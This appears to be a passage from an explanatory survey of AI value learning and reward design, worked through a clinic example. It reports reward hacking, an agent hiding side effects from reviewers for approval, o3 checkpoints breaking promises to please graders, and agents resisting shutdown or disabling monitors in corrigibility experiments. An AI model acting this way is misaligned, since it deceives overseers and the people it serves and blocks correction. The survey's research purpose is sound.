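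None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about what actions lead to, or about how much people discount the future. Suppose a patient chooses an outcome worth 1 now over an outcome worth 1.2 in a year, because she values anything a year away at 0.8 times its full worth, which makes the later outcome worth 0.96 to her today. A system that assumes she doesn't discount will infer that she likes the later outcome less. If both outcomes become available at the same time, it will choose the one worth 1, even though she prefers the other. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, because researchers often set the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

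These theorems require exact agreement, so they leave open whether a nearly correct model would give nearly correct answers. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measured the size of the errors. It found that, for a very wide class of choice models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour, the discount rate or the assumed effects of actions can be enough to rule out a guarantee of accurate inference. Inference may still work well without a guarantee on ordinary problems such as choosing a route, where developers can check recommendations against new trips. The lack of a guarantee is more worrying when an agent will apply the inferred values to situations unlike any in the records.

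People's choices also change as they learn. The doctors may have preferred B until they saw enough patients recover on A. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on uncertain or error-prone people assumed that the way they chose stayed fixed, and drops that assumption.

### What evaluators believe they saw

Some systems learn from people's judgements of an AI's behaviour instead of from people's own actions. These judgements can also rest on false beliefs. In a well-known early experiment, human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Reward models, which developers train on people's comparisons of outputs, can go wrong in the same way.

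Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluators thought they saw a grasp, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. In the paper's model, an evaluator's score is a sum over features of the behaviour, each weighted by how strongly she believes it is present:

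score = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

Suppose an evaluator at the clinic values a cure at 1 and the loss of speech at −1.5, and the system has to infer both numbers. She reads a file that doesn't mention speech, assumes the patient can talk, and scores the case 1, but the patient is mute. A system that ignores her belief learns that curing a patient who ends up mute is worth 1, while one that models her belief learns that a cure with speech is worth 1 and has no evidence yet about losing speech. If she then gives −0.5 to a patient she correctly believes is cured but mute, the second system can subtract 1 from −0.5 and infer that losing speech is worth −1.5.

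Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs, across all the cases they see, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If every file left out speech, no amount of feedback would reveal its value. The system also has to know what the evaluators believe, which is hard when nobody has a list of the features they think in. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the exact one if its features translate suitably into the evaluators' features. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it remains to be tested whether such a model would capture real evaluators' mistakes.

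### An agent that is unsure of the values

All these methods can leave an agent confident in the wrong utility function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests making the agent's uncertainty part of its task. It defines a game in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. The agent always aims to get reward for the person. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee rather than want coffee itself.

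The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the agent. In the paper's example, she makes two office supplies while the agent watches, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Her own output is worth most, 1.02, if she makes two staples. But an agent that assumes she is maximising the value of her own output would infer that she prefers staples, without being able to tell that the preference is slight, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. An agent that assumes people always act to maximise their own immediate reward would misinterpret someone who is trying to teach it.

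Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, analyses an agent that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose the clinic has only treatment C left. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new patient values a mute cure at 0.7, which makes C worth 0.63, and a 40 per cent chance that she values it at −0.5, which makes C worth −0.45.

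| What the agent does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Gives C without asking | 0.198 |
| Gives no treatment | 0 |
| Asks, and she always answers in her own interest | 0.378 |
| Asks, and she answers wrongly 20% of the time | 0.266 |
| Asks, and she answers wrongly 40% of the time | 0.155 |

If the person always chooses well, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. But once the patient is wrong more than about 32 per cent of the time, this agent does better by giving C without asking. If it were certain that C was worth 0.63, it would do worse by asking whenever she might answer wrongly. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the agent becomes surer of her values or less confident in her judgement. Sometimes that is right, as in the paper's example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't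 offer the child an off switch. But an agent with a bad model of human choice could become certain of the wrong values and so override the patient. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an agent serving an irrational person can gain by taking control of that person's behaviour.

For years researchers could solve such games only in tiny settings. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster method that also relaxed the assumption of a rational human. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) then trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the completed share of the house from about 71 to 80 per cent while cutting the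 player's building actions from 200 to 158. It also saved real players many actions, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

The experiment shows that an agent can act well under enormous uncertainty about a goal. But the goal was a definite blueprint that the player could see, and the assistant had practised with a model of how players build. A patient with gaps in her preferences has no such blueprint. *The Specification Trap* objects that an agent can be unsure which utility function a person has and still assume that she has one.

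### The right values with different beliefs

Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) argues that even if the agent infers the first patient's utility function exactly, it can still do what she strongly opposes, because it combines her values with its own beliefs. If the agent believes that only 5 per cent of the patients whom C cures lose their speech, it calculates C's value as 0.9 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5)) = 0.83, and prescribes C over A. The patient believes that every cure by C takes away speech, so she values C at −0.45.

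Demski's alternative is for the agent to choose the action that is best by the person's probabilities as well as her utilities. This would also avoid the problem that the agent can't fully separate her probabilities from her utilities by observing her choices. If a doctor gives little weight to a side effect, it may be because she thinks it has a 1 per cent chance and a utility of −10, or a 10 per cent chance and a utility of −1. Either way, it lowers the treatment's expected utility by 0.1. An agent that uses her probabilities and utilities together needs only the product of the two.

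The obvious objection is that people want help from an agent partly because it knows more than they do. One commenter on Demski's post imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers, and argued that it should buy the ticket even if its owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski replied that the owner would approve of the purchase if they had reason to trust the AI's beliefs about lotteries, and shouldn't want the AI to buy the ticket otherwise.

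The reply is convincing about permission, but it makes the agent's usefulness depend on how well people can judge its beliefs. If the agent is right about C, following the patient's probabilities would give her a treatment worth 0.5 instead of one worth 0.83. She would lose her voice if the agent is wrong and its probabilities are followed. Knowing her utility function doesn't help either of them decide whose probabilities to use. She would need to see the agent's estimate of the risk to her speech, separately from its recommendation, and have some evidence of how accurate its past estimates had been.

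## An agent that maximises a predictor's model of human judgement

A system can learn to predict which of two results people will prefer without separating their values from their beliefs and mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, this system is called the *reward model*. Developers train a second model, the agent (which papers often call the "policy"), to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

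### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model are pairs of outputs, with a record of which one a person preferred. The model gives each output *y* a score *r*(*y*), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)])).

This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning with *k* set to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training maximises the log score of the model's predictions, so it rewards accurate predictions of what people choose.

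Suppose the clinic asks reviewers who share the first patient's values to compare case files. They prefer a healthy recovery to no recovery 73.1 per cent of the time, and no recovery to a mute cure 62.2 per cent of the time. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 reproduce both figures, so the reward model has recovered her utility function.

But if the file doesn't mention speech, reviewers will still mistake a cure that leaves the patient mute for a healthy recovery, so an accurate reward model will score that file 1. Suppose the agent both chooses the treatment and writes the file. Treatment C averages −0.45 with an honest file and 0.9 with a file that leaves out speech. Since 0.9 beats treatment A's 0.5, the agent picks C and leaves out speech. The reward model's prediction is correct, because the reviewers would approve. But the agent is maximising their predicted approval instead of what is good for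 the patient, which was the intended objective.

The reward model adds its own errors to those of the reviewers. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, the agent maximises "a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself". If the model overrates a confident tone, the agent is rewarded for sounding confident even when real reviewers would be unimpressed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual training loop. The agent writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the agent maximises the average of

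*r*(*y*) − *β* · KL.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's probabilities for different outputs have moved from the original model's, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones.

### Whether language models already supply the function

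Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that language models had made it much easier to specify human values. It discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that advanced AI would be hard to align. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and throws her out. Soares had used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because it was told only to fill a cauldron.

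Barnett separates the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is from the problem of getting an AI to pursue it. He argues that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, because people could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He also stresses that people could see its answers and use them as input to something else. A system that understood human values but lied or stayed silent would be no use as a function.

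Barnett expects MIRI to reply that the hard part was always the second one, inner alignment. The title of Bensinger's essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", summarises this reply. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values, but he objects that MIRI used to present both parts as hard. He also reads Bensinger's essay differently, as a warning about an AI that cares too much about the exact function it was given and not at all about what its designers meant.

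Barnett is largely right on the first part. Nobody at the clinic has to think of speech and write down a penalty for losing it, because a language model's answer about treatment C will include it. But the argument has two gaps. An ordinary person's judgement may differ from this patient's, as the surveys of laryngeal cancer patients and healthy people showed. And a function that is as good as a person on the outcomes people usually ask about may be much worse on the outcomes an agent finds by searching for high scores.

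### How well models predict people's judgements

Agreement with people can be high on the cases a developer checks and much lower elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a language model that graded the output of other systems. Its developers tuned the grading instructions on 15 code directories until the grades exactly matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same instructions produced exact matches only 51.9 per cent of the time. These figures cover one grader on one kind of task, so they are weak evidence about models in general, but a clinic that tested its reward model only on the files it had used for tuning could be misled in the same way.

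The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The biases it lists include preferences for long answers, flattery, and answers that include claims of their own quality. An agent can learn to exploit a bias because, unlike noise, it is consistent from case to case. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early example, in which models fooled the models grading them against a list of criteria by adding wordy assessments of their own work.

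*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a system that looks for defects and explains what it finds. One rewrite raised the grader's score for the explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent simply by imitating the wording the grader favoured, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### What happens as optimisation increases

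A rare error in a reward model does little harm when an agent tries a few options and a lot of harm when it tries thousands. Suppose 99 out of 100 of the clinic agent's draft recommendations are honest, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them accurately. The other draft contains a trick that leads the reward model to score it at 3, although its true value is −1. The agent writes *n* drafts and submits the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-n sampling*.

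| Drafts written | Average score of the chosen draft | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.26 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

More search helps the patient up to about ten drafts, but beyond that it mostly finds the trick. The score rises throughout the table, so someone watching only the score couldn't tell when to stop. Researchers call the harmful extra search *over-optimisation*.

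The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking the decline with human raters would have taken a huge number of labels, so a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices, optimised agents against those, and checked the results with the gold-standard model. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

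*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. (This β has nothing to do with the price of moving in the training loop.) With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. By 25 it has fallen to 0.98, and at about 55 the agent is no better than when it started.

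*The Veto Variable* notes that the "truth" in this experiment was itself a fixed model, so applying the curve to real people is an inference. The curve also isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score* points out that if a reward model overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and no amount of search will make things worse. The result depends on whether search favours the outputs that the model overrates most.

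Since 2022, researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the agent directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline can begin before the agent has finished its first pass through the training data.

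A recent example is a legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Training raised its reward but lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon. At three early checkpoints, accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50 to 44 to 33 per cent as the reward rose. The measured KL divergence was still below 0.01 at the third checkpoint, so staying close to the original model did not prevent the loss of accuracy in this case.

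Developers have several partial remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combining several reward models, and randomly dropping some grading criteria at each step so that the agent never trains on the same list twice. It also proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Developers can also collect new human judgements of the agent's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. In the clinic, reviewers would see the trick and mark it down. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less. If reviewers can't see the fault, as with a file that leaves out speech, new judgements only confirm the old score.

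### What the trained agent responds to

An agent trained to get high scores may act on what people want, or on what the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The o3 experiment that Rogero describes comes from this paper. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and the model answers 4 because a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even numbers.

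To measure the tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set the grader prefers one way of building a list in the Python programming language and users prefer another. In the other set the preferences are swapped. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses the first style:

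grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it.

If the first copy used the style 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a style might reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Putting the preferences into training documents instead of the prompt also makes the model less likely to recognise a test.

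Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had independently judged to have picked up the habit less strongly. The method was less reliable on models trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party for all three models on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it showed a model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader.

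The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other, so it is unlikely that the growth came simply from later checkpoints being better at absorbing invented documents.

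Another test involves honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but then it can't finish its task without that tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree about what to reward, with one rewarding finished tasks and the other rewarding honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
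|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. The large change was in the other column, where the model became honest because of what it had learned about the grader, even though those documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent would probably conclude that the model valued honesty.

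This result comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The grader in those documents was an automatic code grader, not a model of human approval. But the result complicates the idea that a model knows human values and just isn't motivated by them. These checkpoints did respond to someone's preferences, and increasingly to the grader's. If an agent trained on a reward model generalises in the same way, it will pursue predicted approval, as designed, even where that differs from what is good for the patient. Adding more varied training cases may not help, because a reward-seeking agent that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as one that serves the patient.

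### Making an agent accept corrections

If the clinic discovers that its agent has been leaving speech out of files, it will want to correct the reward model and retrain the agent. An agent that maximises its current score over many future patients has a reason to prevent this, because it would no longer pursue that score after retraining. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove that reason. The paper defines a *corrigible* goal as one that never makes it worthwhile for the agent to avoid updates sent through designated channels.

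The method first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that every action *a* comes in two versions: *a*₀ refuses any update that arrives and *a*₁ accepts it. A predictor then estimates Q(*s*, *a*₀), the total future reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action in situation *s* and refuses. The agent receives this prediction as its reward for either version, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

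reward for *a*₀ = Q(*s*, *a*₀)

reward for *a*₁ = Q(*s*, *a*₀) + δ.

The agent gets its reward as soon as it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and its goal gives no weight to later rewards. Later events can't change the reward it has already received, so it gains nothing by blocking an update.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. It has to pass a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. In Hudson's first experiment, the target is worth 32, each step multiplies its value by 0.95, the tile triggers a request 90 per cent of the time and the bonus is 8. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4.

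| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button, because that scores 15.6 instead of 1.9. After the transformation, it does best by going straight and accepting. Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided the goal doesn't itself place value on which goal the agent has. He also proves that, under the same condition, the agent does as well by the original goal as before until someone requests an update.

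The first experiment had two such tiles, each with its own button, but only one was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of tests when both tiles were active and 92 per cent when only the designated one was. These rates are about as high as possible, since the tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained in the ordinary way, or with an extra reward for shutting down, never reached 10 per cent. Agents that were unable to refuse often pressed the designated tile's button instead, in up to 80 per cent of tests.

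In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents picked the supervised fruit and refused the update. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 pieces of it on average, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. Agents with the transformed goal picked supervised fruit and accepted the update. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce, agents given that reward accepted only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for agents with the transformed goal.

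A 2026 revision of the paper adds an experiment in which three language models could pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor read their reasoning. When the prompt told them they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when the prompt described the transformed goal. However, the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the experiment may show little more than that they follow instructions. Nobody has yet trained a language model on the transformed reward.

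Such training would need good predictions of what happens when the agent refuses an update. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's less technical account, objected that learning these predictions means running an agent that resists correction for many steps, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that developers could start with a pretrained model that already predicts the world well, though the agent would still have to refuse some updates during training. The commenter also doubted that trained models pursue their reward at all. Hudson agreed that they may not, but argued that the method would still reinforce accepting updates at every step.

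The transformation doesn't improve the goal itself. In the language-model test, the models cheated 92 per cent of the time under the transformed goal, about as often as before. Someone has to notice the fault and send the update, which is the difficult part with a reward-seeking agent because it can score well on the evaluations meant to reveal the fault.

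## A predictor that recommends an action and is paid by the outcome's rating

An agent trained on reviewers' approval can gain by leaving a treatment's effect on speech out of a patient's file. The omission earns it nothing if the patient rates the result herself after the treatment, because she knows whether she can speak. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, a predictor recommends an action and forecasts its outcomes. The decision maker takes that action, then pays the predictor using a *decision scoring rule*, a formula based on the forecast and the outcome that occurs. The rule is *proper* if the predictor maximizes its expected payment by recommending the best action for the decision maker and forecasting honestly. The formula needs the utility of the outcome that occurred, which in the clinic is the patient's rating.

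The clinic can't just pay for accurate forecasts, because the predictor would then recommend whichever option has the most predictable results. Suppose the clinic uses Brier's quadratic score in the form that rewards accuracy: twice the probability the predictor gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. An honest predictor expects a score of 0.5 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.82 for C, so it recommends C. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails here because the advice determines which outcome anyone observes.

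### Shares in the patient's rating

Suppose the patient adds 0.5 to each of her values, so that she rates a healthy recovery at 1.5, no recovery at 0.5 and a mute cure at 0. Her preferences stay the same, and treatment A now averages 1, B averages 0.75 and C averages 0.05.

A predictor paid a fixed share of the rating, say a tenth, has an expected payment of 0.1 from A, 0.075 from B and 0.005 from C, so it recommends A. But its payment is the same whether or not it reports to the clinic how good A is.

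To find that out too, the clinic can ask the predictor what average rating it expects. If the predictor reports *m* and the patient later gives the rating *y*, the clinic pays

*m* · *y* − *m*²/2.

If the true average is μ, the predictor's expected payment is *m*μ − *m*²/2, which equals μ²/2 − (*m* − μ)²/2. The subtracted term penalizes a wrong estimate and is zero only when *m* equals μ. An honest predictor's expected payment is therefore μ²/2, which is highest for the best treatment.

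This amounts to selling the predictor shares in the patient's rating. One share pays *y*. The price starts at zero and rises in proportion to the amount the predictor has bought, reaching 1 when it owns a whole share, so *m* shares cost *m*²/2 in total. The predictor buys until the price equals what it expects a share to pay, so the amount it buys equals its estimate of *y*.

| Recommended treatment | Average rating | Shares bought | Expected income | Cost of shares | Expected payment |
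|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells the predictor shares like these. The price must never fall as the predictor buys more, and it must be the same whatever action the predictor recommends. If shares in C were cheaper than shares in A, the predictor might recommend C to get the lower price.

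The payment also has to rise linearly with the rating. Suppose the clinic paid the square of the rating instead. The predictor's expected payment would be 1.25 for recommending A, but 1.35 for recommending a treatment with a 60 per cent chance of health and a 40 per cent chance of muteness, even though that treatment's average rating is only 0.9.

Finally, the predictor must never hold a negative number of shares, so the patient added 0.5 to her values. On her original scale, C averages −0.45. With the same formula, a predictor that recommended C and reported −0.45 would be *selling short*, so it would profit from a bad result. It would expect 0.101 from C and only 0.031 from B, so it would recommend C whenever A was out of stock.

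The ban on short-selling generally applies to groups of experts too, as long as the others' reports don't rule out anything a given expert might know. A doctor who discovers that a popular treatment is useless can't make money by betting against it. The clinic also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. It will pay some experts whose information made no difference. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's pay on how much the clinic would have paid in advance to learn what that expert knows.

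### Why the payment reveals only an average

Suppose the predictor correctly believes that A brings a healthy recovery half the time and no recovery otherwise. It could instead report a 2/3 chance of healthy recovery and a 1/3 chance of losing speech. That false forecast also averages 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1, so *m* is still 1 and the predictor still expects 0.5. The patient gets the right treatment but goes in fearing a side effect it doesn't have.

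The clinic could discourage this particular lie by fining the predictor whenever something happens that it had called impossible. Half of A's patients don't recover, so the fine would often apply. But the predictor could avoid the fine by reporting a 60 per cent chance of healthy recovery, 20 per cent of no recovery and 20 per cent of muteness. This forecast also averages 1, and it allows for everything that can happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule can make such a lie cost the predictor anything, unless the treatment's average is at the top or bottom of the scale.

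The proof first shows that an honest predictor must have the same expected payment for recommending either of two treatments with the same average rating. Suppose a rule's expected payment were 0.01 higher for A than for B, which has the same average rating but different outcomes. If B improved very slightly, it would become the better choice. But its expected payment would also change only slightly, so the predictor would still earn more by recommending A, and the rule wouldn't be proper.

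The 60-20-20 forecast would be true of a mixed group of patients in which a fifth respond as patients really do to A. The rest have a 62.5 per cent chance of healthy recovery, 12.5 per cent of no recovery and 25 per cent of muteness, which also gives an average rating of 1. Since equal average ratings earn equal pay, an honest predictor expects the same pay, *V*, for that fifth, for the rest and for the whole group.

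The 60-20-20 forecast is honest for the whole group, so it earns *V* there. It can't earn more than *V* on either part, because no report beats an honest one, so it must earn exactly *V* on both. For the patients who respond as they do to A, the forecast is false but earns as much as an honest one.

The predictor doesn't gain by lying, but it has no incentive to work out the separate probabilities. Hudson counts this as a drawback because those probabilities can be useful in themselves. A patient who believes she has a 20 per cent chance of losing her voice might spend the week before treatment recording it.

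Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one way around the theorem: a predictor could maximize the rating first, and accuracy only when two recommendations tie. A single payment can't reproduce that order of priorities, because however small the bonus for accuracy is, two treatments can differ in value by less than the bonus.

### Adding a bonus for accuracy

A later result seems to contradict the theorem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a predictor paid the decision maker's utility plus a small bonus for accuracy has a strict incentive both to bring about the best action and to forecast that action's outcomes honestly.

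Suppose the clinic pays the predictor the patient's rating plus a bonus of at most 0.2, based on a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For A, an honest forecast earns an average bonus of 0.15, for a total of 1.15. The 60-20-20 forecast earns an average bonus of 0.136, for a total of 1.136. Lying now reduces the predictor's pay by 0.014, and recommending A still earns much more than recommending B or C.

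The two results are consistent because Boeken and colleagues assume the decision maker knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than the largest possible bonus, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer require a rule to work whatever the predictor believes. Suppose the clinic adds treatment D, which always brings partial relief that the patient rates at 0.96. D is slightly worse than A, but its result is certain, so an honest forecast earns the full bonus. The predictor expects to be paid 1.16 if it recommends D and 1.15 if it recommends A, so it recommends D.

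Boeken and colleagues suggest that the assumption might hold for a high-stakes yes-or-no decision, such as whether to have a risky operation. A clinic that needs a predictor to forecast its treatments' recovery rates will rarely know how far apart those rates are. But it can limit the damage by capping the bonus, because the predictor can never gain by recommending a treatment that is worse than the best one by more than the maximum bonus. If the maximum were 0.01, the patient could lose at most 0.01 on average. The false forecast for A would then reduce the predictor's payment by only 0.0007, which may be too little to encourage careful forecasting.

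### Which preferences allow honest advice

So far the decision maker has wanted the highest average rating. Chen and colleagues let her rank outcome distributions in other ways and ask when a payment rule can make a predictor recommend her favourite. They prove that such a rule exists if and only if a *convex* function represents her ranking, subject to a technical condition on the function's slope. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two distributions is never higher than the average of its values for the two, weighted as in the mixture.

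A predictor told which of two distributions applies can fit its report to that one, so its expected payment is, on average, at least as high as when it is told only the mixture of the two. The expected payment is therefore always a convex function of the distribution, and it can match only preferences that a convex function represents.

Some reasonable preferences fail this test. Suppose the clinic has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Ann and Ben, and it would rather toss a coin than pick one of them, because it thinks the toss is fairest. Under any payment rule, the predictor expects to be paid at least as much for naming Ann, or for naming Ben, as for recommending the toss, so no rule can give it a reason to recommend the toss.

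Expected utility passes the test because its value for a mixture is exactly the average. If the function is *strictly* convex, so that a mixture's value is always below the average, a rule can also give the predictor a strict incentive to report the full distribution. Someone with strictly convex preferences likes predictable outcomes for their own sake. The bonus in Boeken and colleagues' rule has the same effect as a slight liking of this kind in the patient, so it draws out the full forecast but can also favour D over A. Oesterheld noted the link between strict convexity and full forecasts in 2023, but couldn't think why anyone's preferences would be strictly convex.

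### Risk and the cost of information

Chen and colleagues assume that the expert wants to maximise the average payment, which they consider reasonable when payments are small. An expert who dislikes risk may give different advice. Suppose a consultant's fee equals the patient's rating, and the consultant values a fee by its square root. On average, treatment A is then worth 0.966 to the consultant and D 0.980, so the consultant recommends D even though A is better for the patient.

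*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a correction from earlier work that adjusts the payment so the expert's satisfaction with it equals the intended score. The clinic would pay this consultant the square of the rating. It would have to know the consultant's attitude to risk, though, because the same payment would lead someone indifferent to risk to favour gambles. AI developers usually train systems to maximise average reward, so the problem is probably less pressing for AI systems.

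Experts may also have to spend time or money to find out which action is best. Suppose a test costs a consultant 0.1 and would raise the patient's average rating by 0.3. A consultant paid a tenth of the rating would gain 0.03 from the test and wouldn't run it, while one paid half would gain 0.15 and would run it.

In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the payment scheme that guarantees the smallest shortfall from the ideal result when the decision maker doesn't know what information is available or what it costs. With a single expert, that scheme pays the expert half of whatever the decision maker gains compared with acting without advice. The decision maker then falls short by at most half of what the ideal information would be worth to her before costs. Half is a lot to pay a consultant, but it matters less for an AI system if its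 reward is only a number in training, which costs the decision maker nothing to provide.

### Oesterheld's two designs

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes decision scoring rules as a partial workaround for the difficulty of paying a single predictor. In the 2023 exchange with Hudson, Oesterheld proposed two ways to make these rules more useful.

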